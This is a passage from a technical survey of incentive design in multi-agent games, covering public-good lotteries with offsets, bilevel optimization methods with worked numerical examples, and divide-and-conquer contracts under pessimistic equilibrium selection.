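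This line of work began with incentives to secure minimum contributions. In *Stability constrained incentive design for distributed frequency control of power grid*, Zhu and Li divided a prize among the operators of different parts of a grid in proportion to how well their controllers damp disturbances. The grid is stable if every operator's contribution exceeds 1, so Zhu and Li calculated a prize large enough to ensure this. They used no offsets. A year later, in *Optimal incentive design for distributed stabilizing control of nonlinear dynamic networks*, Kim and Zhu (2015) perturbed the game so that the planner could also reach the social optimum.

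With offsets, a minimum contribution is a linear constraint. Suppose shop 1 gains 3 ln(1 + G) and shop 2 gains ln(1 + G), so G* is still 3, and the planner wants each shop to spend at least 2. The marginal benefits at G* are 0.75 and 0.25, so the program is

choose R, c₁ and c₂ to minimize R
subject to c₁ + c₂ = 3, c₁ + 0.75R ≥ 2 and c₂ + 0.25R ≥ 2.

The program's solution is a prize of 1 and offsets of 1.25 and 1.75. In an ordinary lottery, shop 2 would not spend 2 until the prize reached about 11.4, and the shops would then fund only 2.41 of lighting. But the prize of 1 is unrealistically low, because the program leaves out two conditions the planner also needs.

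### Why the response is affine

The lottery's equilibrium response is generally curved, as it was for the two identical shops without offsets. But the curved parts depend only on G, which the planner's first priority fixes, so the response is affine over the remaining incentives. It also has no kinks there, because every agent spends a positive amount under each of those incentives.

This suggests looking for other exact convex programs in problems where the planner's main objective determines the quantities that make the response curved, and the first-order conditions are linear in the remaining degrees of freedom. The lottery planner chooses n + 1 numbers, uses one degree of freedom to reach G*, and can use the other n to satisfy its constraints. It can optimize over the incentives directly, whereas the planner with a separate price for each agent optimized over actions and then recovered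 the prices.

This argument assumes that the planner puts lighting quality ahead of the size of the prize. A planner willing to accept slightly worse lighting for a much smaller prize would not fix G at G*, and Kim and Zhu's theorem would not apply.

Nor does it apply when the constraints rule out G*. Suppose the street has lampposts for only 2 of lighting. The convex program then has no feasible point, even though the planner can still do well. The same algebra gives a way around this. For any target G, let

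k = (h₁′(G) + … + hₙ′(G) − 1)/(n − 1).

If every agent spends something, the lottery provides G when the offsets sum to G − kR/(1 − k), and agent i then spends

sᵢ = cᵢ + R(hᵢ′(G) − k)/(1 − k)².

Both expressions are affine in R and c when G is fixed, so the planner can search over the single number G and solve a convex problem for each value. For the two identical shops and a target of 2, k is 1/3. With a prize of 2 and offsets of 0.5, each shop spends 2, and the combined 4 pays for the prize and 2 of lighting. The total payoff is 2.39, the highest possible with these lampposts.

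### Who pays for the public good

At an equilibrium that provides G*, the number of counted tickets equals the prize, so each agent's expected winnings are sᵢ − cᵢ. Its payoff is therefore

(sᵢ − cᵢ) + hᵢ(G*) − sᵢ = hᵢ(G*) − cᵢ.

On average, the agent gets back everything it spends except the offset. The offsets are therefore lump-sum contributions that split the cost of the public good, and the size of the prize doesn't affect anyone's expected payoff. In the example with a prize of 4, each identical shop ends with 2.77 − 1.5 = 1.27, the same as it would with a prize of 400.

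Every agent is at least as well off as with no public good if cᵢ ≤ hᵢ(G*), which is a linear constraint. One way to satisfy it is to set each offset to G*·hᵢ′(G*), the agent's marginal benefit times the amount provided. These offsets add up to G*, and each is below the agent's total benefit because the benefit is concave. Economists call such charges Lindahl prices. *Lotteries and Lindahl Prices in Public Good Provision* shows that lotteries with weighted tickets can implement them too. With offsets, the planner can also divide the cost in other ways.

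Kim and Zhu point out in their Remark 5.1 that the planner may need to add a participation constraint, but the formula they give is different:

sᵢ − cᵢ + R·hᵢ(G*) − R·sᵢ ≥ 0.

This would be correct if the agent received its share of a prize of 1 instead of R. For the identical shops with a prize of 4, the left side is −0.91, so the formula would rule out an incentive that gives each shop 1.27. The formula also contains the product R·sᵢ, which makes the constraint non-convex when sᵢ depends on R and cᵢ. The linear condition avoids both problems.

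In the example with minimum spending, shop 2 gains only 1.39 from the lighting, so an offset of 1.75 leaves it worse off than with no lottery. Adding the condition c₂ ≤ 1.39 raises the smallest prize from 1 to about 2.45. Shop 2 still spends 2, but more of that money now buys tickets that count.

### When the computed incentive has no equilibrium

The first-order conditions cover only small changes in spending. Suppose the two identical shops have offsets of 1.5 each, as before, but the prize is only 0.5. By the formula, each should spend 1.75 and end with 1.27.

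If shop 1 spends nothing instead, sales fall to 1.75, which still covers the prize, so the lottery goes ahead. Sales are now 1.25 less than the sum of the offsets, so the total count is −1.25. Shop 1's count is −1.5, so its share of the prize is −1.5/−1.25 = 1.2. It wins 0.6 and gets 1.25 of lighting, which it values at 1.62, so its payoff is 2.22.

Shop 1 can do even better by spending 1.24. The total count is then −0.01, its share is 26, and its payoff is about 14.3. Its winnings grow without limit as its spending approaches 1.25 from below, so shop 1 has no best response to 1.75.

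No other pair of actions is an equilibrium at this prize. A shop can win an unlimited amount in this way unless its rival spends exactly 1.5 or spends more than 3, and neither exception leads to an equilibrium. This counterexample uses only Kim and Zhu's payoff formula, and it contradicts their statement that there is exactly one equilibrium for every positive prize and every list of offsets. They argue that the payoffs are concave, and later that there is no discontinuity because sales exceed the offsets at the equilibrium. Sales do exceed the offsets at the point they compute, but an agent that deviates can push sales below the offsets.

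We can repair the program by keeping the total count positive whatever one agent does. At the computed point, the others spend R + G* − sᵢ. Agent i would bring total sales down to G*, where the count is zero, by cutting its own spending to

cᵢ − R(1 − hᵢ′(G*)).

If this number is negative for every agent, nobody can reach that point alone. Alternatively, if the prize is larger than G*, the planner cancels the lottery before sales fall that far. So it is enough that either

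R > G*, or cᵢ < R(1 − hᵢ′(G*)) for every agent.

Under either condition, as long as the lottery runs, each agent's payoff is concave in its own spending, so an agent whose spending satisfies the first-order condition cannot gain from any change in it, large or small.

The agent may still prefer to cancel the lottery. It can do this alone by withdrawing if it spends more than G* at the computed point, because the others' spending then doesn't cover the prize. Canceling gives it zero, so the planner must keep such an agent's offset at or below hᵢ(G*). For example, with a prize of 4 and offsets of 2.9 and 0.1, the first of the identical shops would end with −0.13. It spends 4.9, so it can cancel the lottery by withdrawing and end with zero.

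All these conditions are linear, so adding them keeps the program convex. The planner can solve it once with each of the two alternatives and use the better solution. In the example with minimum spending, both alternatives require a prize above 3. A prize of 3.1 with offsets of 1.7 and 1.3 meets every condition. This is about three times the prize the original program gave, but much less than 11.4.

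Because the inequalities are strict, no smallest prize satisfies them, and the planner has to choose a margin. The original program also has no smallest prize when the planner has no constraints g, because any positive prize reaches G* in theory. As the prize approaches zero, the agents' computed spending approaches their offsets, and the scheme becomes a list of compulsory fees.

Kim and Zhu later published a journal version, *Optimal Bilevel Lottery Design for Multiagent Systems* (2023). Its abstract says the approximation is exact under "mild sufficient conditions", as the preprint's does, and mentions no lower limit on the prize.

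### Fines and weighted tickets

The second repair allows very small prizes in large groups. Summing the condition over all agents gives R > G*/(n − 1), so with 100 agents the prize only has to exceed about 1% of the cost of the public good. For the earlier group of 100 shops, an ordinary lottery needed a prize of more than 3.2 million dollars to raise 2,700 dollars for lighting. With an offset of 30 dollars per shop, a prize of 40 dollars raises the full 3,000.

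Each of the 100 shops spends 30.40 dollars and expects to win 40 cents from the 40-dollar prize, so the prize can hardly be what persuades them. A shop that spends nothing owes a fine of 125 dollars. Without the fine, it would keep about 55 dollars' worth of lighting, while paying would leave it a net gain of about 25 dollars. The participation constraint doesn't remove the temptation to spend nothing, because it compares the scheme with having no lighting at all.

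A charity that can't collect fines could give such a shop no share of the prize. The shops would then contribute only if withdrawing put enough of the lighting at risk, which requires a prize of about 208,000 dollars. Each shop would spend about 2,110 dollars to contribute 30. The offsets still help, since this prize funds all the lighting and is much smaller than the ordinary lottery's, but most of the saving is lost.

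In small groups, the risk of losing the public good can be enough to keep participants from withdrawing. With a prize of 4 and offsets of 1.5, neither of the two identical shops gains by withdrawing, even if the charity never fines anyone. If one withdrew, the other's 3.5 wouldn't cover the prize, and the charity would cancel the lottery.

Franke and Leininger correct the lottery by weighting tickets instead, and show that this is equivalent to a fair raffle with a different ticket price for each buyer. For example, counting someone's tickets double has the same effect as selling them at half price. A weight changes the price of each additional ticket, while an offset charges a fee before the first ticket counts. Weights never make an agent's share negative, so a charity without the power to tax or fine can use them.

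But weights are less flexible, because they can't lead two identical agents to G*. For two agents that differ, Franke and Leininger (2014), in *On the Efficient Provision of Public Goods by Means of Biased Lotteries*, calculate the smallest prize that works. If ĥ is the ratio (1 − h₂′(G*))/(1 − h₁′(G*)), this prize is

4ĥG*/(ĥ − 1)²,

which grows without limit, relative to G*, as the agents become more alike.

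They also find that participation can fail. In the earlier example with benefits of 2√G and √G, the optimal amount of the public good is 2.25, and the smallest prize that reaches it is 18. The first agent then spends 13.5, has an even chance of winning the prize and gains 3 from the public good, so its expected payoff is −1.5. No other combination of weight and prize that reaches 2.25 gives it a positive expected payoff. If its benefit were 3√G, a prize of 12 would make its expected payoff zero.

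With offsets of 1.5 and 0.75, a prize of 3 is enough for the agents with benefits 2√G and √G. They end with payoffs of 1.5 and 0.75, and neither gains by spending less, even if the planner collects no fines. So offsets can be better than weights for a charity too, if the group is small enough for each member to matter.

### A power grid with 20 customers

Kim and Zhu test their program on the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard model of a small transmission grid with 30 nodes, called buses. Twenty buses have customers, six have generators, and 41 lines connect the buses. Demand rises by 30% while generation stays the same, so the supplier has to persuade customers to move some of their electricity use to another hour. Each bus counts as one agent, and its contribution sᵢ is the electricity it moves, valued at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

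The planner has three kinds of constraint. No bus can move more electricity than it uses, the remaining demand can't exceed generation, and no line can carry more than its capacity. Power flows are linear in this model, so all the constraints are linear in the agents' contributions.

The benefit to bus i is (100 + i) ln(1 + G), where i is its number on the grid map. The marginal benefits sum to 1 when 1 + G equals the sum of the coefficients, which is 2,318, so G* is 2,317 dollars. The highest total payoff is

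2,318 × ln 2,318 − 2,317 ≈ 15,644 dollars.

Kim and Zhu give this figure for their solution, but give $7,142 for the same quantity when they first calculate G*. Only the larger figure matches their formula.

The program's solution is a prize of 3,358 dollars, and we can find this number without a solver. The system's usual peak load is 189.2 megawatts, according to *A Sensitivity-based Approach for Optimal Siting of Distributed Energy Resources* (2020). At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth 18,920 dollars for one hour, and 24,596 dollars after the 30% increase. Generation is worth 18,921 dollars, so customers have to move at least 5,675 dollars' worth. Total contributions are always R + G* at the optimum, which gives

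R ≥ 5,675 − 2,317 = 3,358 dollars.

The supply balance alone determines the prize, because the other constraints don't raise it any further. The solver also finds a list of offsets that respects the limits at each bus and on each line. The planner's objective is the same for every such list, so the program won't necessarily choose one that divides the cost fairly.

The offsets also control less than half of the total. Bus 30 has a marginal benefit of 130/2,318 at G*, so it moves at least 188 dollars' worth of electricity even if its offset is zero. Across all the buses, these minimums add up to the prize, so the planner can distribute only the other 2,317 dollars as it likes.

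The prize in this study is larger than G*, so it meets the condition of the first repair, and no customer can profit by pushing total contributions below the offsets. But if demand had risen by 20%, customers would have had to move only 3,783 dollars' worth, and the prize would have been 1,466 dollars. The planner would then have needed to check the condition of the second repair, which for bus 30 is an offset below about 1,384 dollars. The average offset is 116 dollars, so the check would probably have succeeded, but the original program doesn't include it.

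Participation is also easy to arrange here. The public good is worth 1,007 dollars to bus 30, about nine times the average offset.

The study tests the computation better than it tests the lottery. Kim and Zhu chose the customers' benefits for illustration and made them depend on bus number, which has no bearing on a real customer's benefit. The customers would also have to move 23% of their electricity use. For comparison, Kim and Zhu cite a lottery for public transport users in Singapore that reduced peak demand by about 7.5%, and a similar project in India that shifted more than 20% of commuters.

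Another difficulty is where the prize money comes from. The charity can pay the winner with the cash that shops spend on tickets, but the supplier receives no cash from customers who run their washing machines at night. It can pay 3,358 dollars out of their contributions only if the electricity they move saves it at least that much. The model assumes that each kilowatt-hour moved is worth 10 cents to the supplier and costs the customer the same amount.

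## Computing incentives when no exact convex form is known

Suppose the planner wants to minimize x₁² + x₂² for the two bus companies but can subsidize only company 1. There are fewer prices than agents, and trips can't be negative, so none of the three exact forms covers the problem. A planner in this position usually tries an incentive, works out which small change would help, makes that change and repeats.

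This problem is small enough to solve by hand, so we can check what a search finds. If we substitute the equilibrium response into the planner's cost, we get a function of the subsidy alone, the reduced cost. Up to a subsidy of 3 it is 36, because company 1 runs no trips. Between 3 and 12 it is

28.8 + (20/9)(p − 4.8)²,

and above 12 it is p². The best subsidy is 4.8, the same as when the planner also needed 15 shuttle-loads of seats.

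### Solving the game for every incentive

The nested method first solves the agents' game at the current incentive. It then uses the sensitivity formula to find the slope of the reduced cost, and moves the incentive a small step downhill. At a subsidy of 6, for example, the equilibrium is (4, 4), and one more unit of subsidy changes the trips by 4/3 and −2/3. The slope is

2·4·(4/3) − 2·4·(2/3) = 16/3.

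With a step of 0.1 times the slope, the subsidy falls to about 5.47, and further steps take it to 4.8. But if the planner starts at a subsidy of 1, the slope is zero, so the subsidy stays at 1 and the cost at 36. In general, the method finds only a stationary point, where no small change improves the planner's cost to first order.

Most of the computing time goes into solving the game again for each incentive. If the bus companies take turns playing best responses, each round cuts their distance from equilibrium to a quarter of what it was, so six-digit accuracy takes about ten rounds per incentive. The planner also has to differentiate the equilibrium, either by solving the linear equations in the sensitivity formula or by recording every step of the equilibrium solver and applying the chain rule backward, which needs more memory.

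A common shortcut is to run the game for only a few rounds and differentiate through those rounds. Liu and colleagues warn that this can lead to the wrong incentive. Suppose the planner differentiates a single round, in which company 1 responds to the subsidy but company 2 hasn't yet responded to company 1. The estimated slope is 2x₁, which is positive whenever company 1 runs any trips, so the planner keeps cutting the subsidy until it reaches 3, where the cost is 36. A second round would correct the direction in this example, but there is no general rule for how many rounds are enough.

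### Moving the incentive and the agents together

Liu and colleagues avoid the inner loop by letting everyone take one step at a time. In each iteration,

1. each agent moves its action a little in the direction that raises its payoff;
2. the planner puts these actions into the sensitivity formula as if they were an equilibrium, which gives an estimated slope;
3. the planner moves the incentive one step down that slope.

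The estimate can be badly wrong at first. Suppose the subsidy is 6 and the companies start at (0, 6). If they adjust by half of their marginal payoffs, they move to (1.5, 6). The estimated slope is then −4, although the true slope is 16/3, so the planner raises the subsidy when it should lower it. If the planner's step is 0.1 times the estimated slope, the subsidy rises to about 6.5 before the companies get close enough to equilibrium for the planner to start lowering it. The subsidy then settles at 4.8.

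If the process stops moving, no agent wants to change its action, so the actions are an equilibrium and the estimated slope is exact. To make sure the process settles, Liu and colleagues shrink the planner's steps in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of iterations, and the agents' steps more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^(2/3). The agents therefore move faster and faster relative to the incentive they respond to.

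Their convergence theorem assumes that payoffs are smooth, that the equilibrium attracts the agents from every starting point, and that any noise in the agents' feedback is unbiased and bounded. It also assumes that the reduced cost is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere at no less than some fixed rate. This last assumption makes the limit globally optimal. Without it, they say, the method can still converge to a local minimum.

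In the bus example, the assumption holds for subsidies from 3 to 12 but fails if the planner may also offer less than 3, where the reduced cost is flat. The planner usually can't check the assumption, because checking requires knowing the equilibrium response over the whole range of incentives.

Under these assumptions, when the agents' actions are unrestricted, the expected squared distance from the best incentive after k iterations shrinks at least as fast as k^(−2/3). Cutting this error bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many iterations. If each agent divides a fixed total among several options, as a group of drivers splits among routes, the guaranteed rate is only k^(−2/7), and the same improvement takes about 3,200 times as many iterations.

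Liu and colleagues' method also needs an extra step when a total is divided among options. Its update multiplies each option's share by a positive factor and then rescales the shares, so a share that reaches zero stays at zero. To prevent this, they mix a small amount of an equal split into the shares after every step, and shrink that amount over time. In a test with tolls on 20 links of the Sioux Falls road network, the method failed after a few iterations without this mixing.

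They compared computing times on a problem with 100 polluting firms, each with its own emission tax:

| Method | Iterations | Milliseconds per iteration | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, chain rule through the solver | 519 | 137.89 | 71.56 |
| Nested, sensitivity formula | 626 | 18.04 | 11.29 |
| Single loop | 813 | 2.57 | 2.09 |

The single loop needed more iterations, but each took much less computation. This is good evidence about speed, but with a separate tax for each firm, the planner could have calculated the supporting taxes without a search. The theorem also doesn't cover the test, because for a fixed total output, welfare is linear in the firms' individual outputs, so the reduced cost isn't strongly convex.

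### Finding the slope without the matrix

The sensitivity formula requires the matrix ∇F, which takes a lot of computation when each agent's action consists of thousands of numbers. Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, get the slope by solving a second game instead. They add the planner's cost, multiplied by a small number δ, to every agent's cost and measure how far the equilibrium moves.

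For the bus companies at a subsidy of 6, adding 0.01(x₁² + x₂²) to each company's cost lowers company 1's trips from 4 to 3.947. Dividing the drop by 0.01 gives 5.26, close to the true slope of 5.33.

This works because the bus companies affect each other equally. In the earlier game where ∇F has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), agent 2 affects agent 1 but agent 1 doesn't affect agent 2. Suppose the planner cares only about agent 1's action and can pay agent 2. Each unit of price paid to agent 2 lowers agent 1's action by 3, but the perturbed game gives a slope of zero because agent 2 doesn't move when agent 1's action becomes costlier. The calculation uses ∇F where it needs the transpose. Ho, Niu and colleagues therefore construct a different second game whose matrix is close to the transpose near the equilibrium.

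When N agents satisfy Rosen's condition with equal weights and some margin, the method finds an approximate stationary point of the reduced cost, where the slope is smaller than a multiple of ε, after roughly N²/ε² gradient evaluations.

One application of the method is to auctions in which winners pay their own bids. Bidders in these auctions bid less than an item is worth to them, and how much less depends on the auction's rules, so the seller has to predict an equilibrium. Such auctions can have several equilibria or none. The method therefore starts near one local equilibrium and changes the rules slowly enough to keep following it, so any guarantee applies only to that equilibrium.

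For one item and two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the learned auction earned expected revenue of 0.404. The highest possible is 0.417, which the seller could reach with a first-price auction that accepts no bids below 0.5. When the two bidders' values had different ranges, the learned auction earned 0.435, against an optimum of 0.453. With two items, it earned 0.842, against 0.878 for an auction designed by another neural network. Nobody has a formula for the best two-item auction, so the optimum could be higher than 0.878.

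### Penalizing departures from equilibrium

Penalty methods treat the agents' actions as variables that the planner can choose, and charge it for violating the first-order conditions. Bemporad (2026), in *NashOpt*, describes an open-source library that solves

choose p and x to minimize F(p, x) + (ρ/2)·(sum of squared residuals),

together with any multipliers. A residual is the amount by which one of the first-order conditions fails. For complementarity between two numbers a and b, the library uses

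√(a² + b²) − a − b,

which is zero exactly when neither number is negative and at least one is zero.

The weight ρ is hard to choose. For the bus companies, let the residuals be F₁ and F₂, since both companies run trips at the optimum. The penalized problem then has the solution

p = 4.8ρ/(ρ + 1.6), with x₁ = p/2 and x₂ = p.

With ρ = 1, the subsidy is 1.85 and the predicted trips are (0.92, 1.85), at a cost of 4.3. But the companies' actual response to this subsidy is (0, 6), at a cost of 36. The prediction is wrong because the penalty is too small, so the planner's penalized objective is lower when the predicted trips violate the equilibrium conditions than when they satisfy them.

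A very large weight causes a different error. With ρ = 10⁸, a residual of 0.001 adds a penalty of 50, far more than the 7.2 the planner could save by raising the subsidy from 3 to 4.8. The solver then works almost entirely on reducing the residuals, and Bemporad warns that it may ignore the planner's objective. The recommended remedy is to solve with a moderate weight, then fix the incentive and recompute the equilibrium. With ρ = 100, this gives a subsidy of 4.72 and a cost of 28.81, close to the optimum.

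In Bemporad's design example, eight agents share one unit of capacity, and the planner sets a price for each agent and one common price coefficient. With a weight of 10⁸, the solver took about a second and returned a loss of 0.5637 for the planner. Different starting points gave different losses, which Bemporad attributes to non-convexity.

The printed solution can be improved without changing any agent's action. All eight agents want more capacity than they can get, so small price changes don't affect what they do. With the same actions, the loss falls to about 0.516 when each agent's price is −2 plus 1.5 times its action and the common coefficient is at its upper limit of 0.2. So the solver found an equilibrium that is not a local optimum for the planner, as would happen if the weight were too large.

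### Several stationary points

In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and its action in each state affects its reward and its next state. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies a planner who adds payments to the rewards of several such agents. The agents don't affect each other, so each follows its own best plan, but the planner's payoff depends on what they all do.

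Their small example has two agents, each with its own goal state. The planner gains 5 if one of them goes to the other's goal instead, and 6 if both do. Agent 1 is willing to switch for a payment of 1 and agent 2 for a payment of 2. The planner is optimistic, so it counts on indifferent agents to switch. There are four stationary points:

| Payments offered | Who switches | Planner's payoff after payments |
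|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Nobody | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Agent 1 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | Agent 2 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | Both | 3 |

All four are local optima. Raising a payment slightly costs money without changing anyone's plan, and lowering a payment that is just high enough to make someone switch plans undoes the switch. A method guaranteed only to find a stationary point could therefore return a payoff of 0 as well as the best payoff, 4.

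Wei, Han and Fu's algorithm adjusts the payments and the agents' plans together, under the constraint that no agent could gain by choosing another plan. They prove that it approaches a stationary point. One part of their error bound shrinks with more iterations and another depends only on the step size, so the planner has to use smaller steps in longer runs to make the whole bound small.

The algorithm was tested with two robots on a 6 × 6 grid. Three runs started with the same payments, 2 for each robot, but with different plans for the robots. The planner's final objective was 0.07, 8.94 and 1.75 in the three runs. The worst result came from the most natural starting point, in which each robot already followed its best plan for the initial payments. In every run, the robots could have gained less than 0.0003 in total by changing their final plans, so the algorithm predicted their behavior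 accurately even when the payments were poor.

### Learning to predict equilibria

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) replaces the equilibrium solver with a neural network. A second network takes a description of a problem and outputs incentives, and the first predicts the resulting equilibrium. Applying the chain rule through that prediction gives the gradient used to train the second network. Once trained, the second network can generate incentives for a new problem without a fresh search.

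The agents in this model play a correlated equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. A coordinator draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each agent its action, and no agent can gain more than a small tolerance, here 0.01, by disobeying. In the coarse version, an agent must decide whether to disobey before seeing its recommendation. Correlated equilibria form a convex set, which Nash equilibria generally don't, so the method can pick out the most random one, which is unique and differentiable in the payoffs almost everywhere.

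The networks handle two-player games with 2 to 16 actions per player. In one task, a principal sees only the outcome of two agents' work and promises them payments based on that outcome. With correlated equilibria, the network predicted that the learned payments would raise the principal's payoff by 0.25 on average, but the gain was only 0.05 when an exact solver computed the equilibrium. By the exact calculation, 48% of the proposed contracts left the principal worse off than offering no payments. With coarse correlated equilibria, the predicted gain was 0.33 and the exact gain was 0.20.

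Thoma and colleagues suggest that the incentive network may be exploiting errors in the predicting network. Starting from the learned contracts, a local search with the exact solver raised the average gains to 0.29 and 0.52. The learned contracts therefore serve better as starting points than as finished incentives. The method doesn't guarantee a stationary point, because both the equilibrium and its derivative are approximate.

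### Global methods for small problems

To find a global optimum, a solver has to rule out every other region of the problem. When the agents' payoffs are quadratic and their constraints linear, it can replace each complementarity condition with a yes-or-no variable. For company 1, the conditions become

x₁ ≤ M·d₁ and F₁ ≤ M·(1 − d₁),

where d₁ is 0 or 1 and M is a number known to be large enough. If d₁ = 0 the company runs no trips, and if d₁ = 1 its marginal payoff is zero. Once the solver fixes all these variables, a planner with a convex cost and linear constraints has a convex problem. There are 2ⁿ such problems for n companies, and branch and bound uses relaxations to avoid solving them all.

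*A Gauss-Seidel method for solving multi-leader-multi-follower games* (Franci, Fabiani and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of rewriting, restricted to variational equilibria, to five competing ride-hailing platforms, each with ten drivers and three areas to serve. Computing each platform's best response to the others took about 0.0135 seconds. A simpler procedure, which alternately fixed the drivers' choices and the platforms' prices, oscillated more and more widely. In that procedure, the platforms ignored the drivers' response when choosing their prices.

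Bemporad solved a larger problem of this type in 0.04 seconds. It had 50 shared inequalities, five numbers for the planner to set, and ten agents who each controlled ten variables. But the planner's goal was to reproduce a known equilibrium, so the solver could stop once the objective reached zero, its lowest possible value. Most planners don't know their optimal value in advance, and proving that a solution is optimal often takes longer than finding it.

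When the planner's problem contains products of continuous variables, the solver also has to divide the variables' ranges into pieces and relax the products on each piece. *Bilevel programming methods for computing single-leader-multi-follower equilibria in normal-form and polymatrix games* (Basilico, Coniglio and colleagues, 2019) does this for a planner who commits to probabilities over its own actions, which affect the agents' payoffs. Within an hour, its methods solved some two-agent games with nine actions per player, or 15 when every payoff was a sum of effects between pairs of players. With five agents, the limits were four actions in general and seven with these pairwise payoffs. These runs used a single processor thread on an older computer, but the number of cases grows so quickly that faster hardware extends the limits only slowly.

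### What a relaxation adds to a local answer

A global solver that runs out of time still gives the planner the best solution found so far and an upper bound on the payoff from any incentive. In games with two agents and up to 25 actions per player, Basilico and colleagues' better solver ended with a bound that was, on average, less than 15% above its best solution. A solution with a 15% gap earns the planner at least 87% of the best possible payoff.

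They also tried a local solver with 30 random starting points. It was much faster, but they call its solutions poor. They write that the median result was 10% to 20% of the optimum in games with up to seven actions, but they label the same numbers in their plot as a gap, which would mean a shortfall of 10% to 20%. In either case, the planner couldn't have determined the size of the shortfall from agreement between several local runs.

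For the bus companies, dropping the complementarity conditions gives the bound. The condition F₂ ≥ 0 still requires x₁/2 + x₂ ≥ 6, and the lowest value of x₁² + x₂² under this constraint is 28.8. A planner whose search stopped at a subsidy of 1, with a cost of 36, knows that it could save at most 7.2. If it restarts from a subsidy of 6 and reaches a cost of 28.8, the bound proves that no other subsidy does better, even though the search guaranteed only a stationary point.

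A large gap is harder to interpret, because either the incentive or the bound may be poor. In the example with two agents and four stationary points, a relaxation that lets the planner choose both agents' plans without paying them gives a bound of 6. The best incentive earns 4, so the gap of 2 comes from the relaxation. Splitting the problem into cases by which agents switch gives best payoffs of 0, 4, 3 and 3. The largest of these is the new bound of 4, which closes the gap.

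## When the predicted equilibrium is not what happens

A proof that an incentive is optimal applies only to the planner's model, and the agents may not behave as the model assumes.

Suppose the supplier offers the two households 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest reward that keeps them within the cable limit of 16. The calculation of this reward is exact, but it assumes that moving x kilowatt-hours causes a nuisance worth x² cents. If the true nuisance is 10% lower, each household moves 20/2.3 ≈ 8.7 kilowatt-hours and together they overload the cable. A reward of 3.4 cents would keep them within the limit even with an error of this size. If the original estimate is right, however, the lower reward reduces the total value from 288 cents to 279.

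The agents may also settle at an equilibrium that the planner didn't intend, or not play an equilibrium at all.

### Paying to rule out a bad equilibrium

Suppose two hospitals each decide whether to adopt a new records system. Adopting costs a hospital 3 and brings it 4, but only if both adopt, because the benefit comes from exchanging records. If both adopt, each nets 1 and neither wants to drop out, so this is an equilibrium. Adoption by neither is also an equilibrium, because a hospital that adopted alone would lose 3. An optimistic planner assumes the hospitals will reach the better equilibrium and therefore pays them nothing.

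A pessimistic planner has to rule out "neither adopts" as an equilibrium. If it offers both hospitals the same reward r, a hospital that adopts alone gains r − 3, so r has to exceed 3. Both hospitals then adopt, and the planner pays just over 6 in total.

But the planner only has to make one hospital willing to adopt alone. If it offers hospital 1 just over 3 and hospital 2 nothing, hospital 1 gains by adopting whether or not hospital 2 does. Hospital 2 can work this out, and if it expects hospital 1 to adopt, it gains 1 by adopting too, even without a reward. The planner pays just over 3 in total, and can recover some of this by charging hospital 2 any amount below 1 for adopting. Economists call this approach divide and conquer.

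The planner can spend even less if the payment may depend on what the other hospital does. The planner could promise each hospital just over 3 if it adopts and the other does not. Each hospital then gains by adopting whatever the other does, so both adopt and the planner pays nothing.

| Scheme | Offer | Net payment when both adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Nothing | 0 |
| Same reward for both | Just over 3 each | Just over 6 |
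| Reward for one | Just over 3 to hospital 1 | Just over 3 |
| Reward for one, charge for the other | Just over 3 to hospital 1, just under 1 from hospital 2 | Just over 2 |
| Promise to a lone adopter | Just over 3 if the other stays out | 0 |

The promise is free only if the planner has the payoffs right. If adopting actually costs hospital 2 more than 4, hospital 2 does not adopt, and the planner has to pay hospital 1 for a useless system.

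Divide and conquer treats identical agents differently. Hospital 1 ends with just over 4 and hospital 2 with at most 1, so requiring equal rewards doubles the regulator's bill from 3 to 6. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies what happens when a planner cannot choose the equilibrium, and when it cannot offer different agents different contracts. The effects depend on whether an agent becomes more or less eager to trade as others trade more. The hospitals become more eager, so paying one of them is enough to bring in the other.

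The order in which the planner wins over the agents matters when they differ. Suppose hospital 2 is twice as large, so that its cost is 6 and its gain 8. If the planner starts with hospital 1, it pays just over 3 and can charge hospital 2 just under 2, for a net cost of just over 1. If it starts with hospital 2, it pays just over 6 and can charge hospital 1 less than 1, for a net cost of more than 5. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* gives a general rule for games with a weighted potential. This is a single function whose changes match each agent's gains up to a scale factor, called the agent's weight. The planner makes the agents willing to accept one after another, from the smallest weight to the largest.

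Chan proves that this scheme is optimal under every assumption about equilibrium selection more pessimistic than potential maximization, which assumes that the agents play the equilibrium with the highest potential. For the equal-sized hospitals, the potential is 0 if neither adopts, −3 if one does and −2 if both do. Rewards add to the potential, so even under potential maximization the planner needs rewards totaling just over 2 to get both to adopt. Divide and conquer with a charge costs the same and also works in the worst case.

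The scheme also has to be public, since hospital 2 adopts without a reward only because it knows what the planner offered hospital 1. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and agents hold passive beliefs. An agent with passive beliefs who receives an unexpected offer doesn't change its view of what the others were offered.

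### Methods for pessimistic design

To rule out "neither adopts", the planner needs r₁ > 3 or r₂ > 3, where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. As in the night-charging scheme, the inequality is strict, so there is no cheapest reward that works. Because either condition is enough, the set of suitable rewards is non-convex. For example, (3.1, 0) and (0, 3.1) both work, but their average, (1.55, 1.55), does not.

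*Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) studies a more general setting. The planner commits to probabilities over a finite list of actions, and the agents, who do not randomize, then play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the planner. Here too, the planner's best payoff is in general a supremum that no strategy attains.

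An optimistic planner in this setting can check each combination of the agents' actions separately. For each one, a linear program finds the planner's best strategy among those that make the combination an equilibrium. The pessimistic problem, which also requires ruling out worse equilibria, is NP-hard even with two agents.

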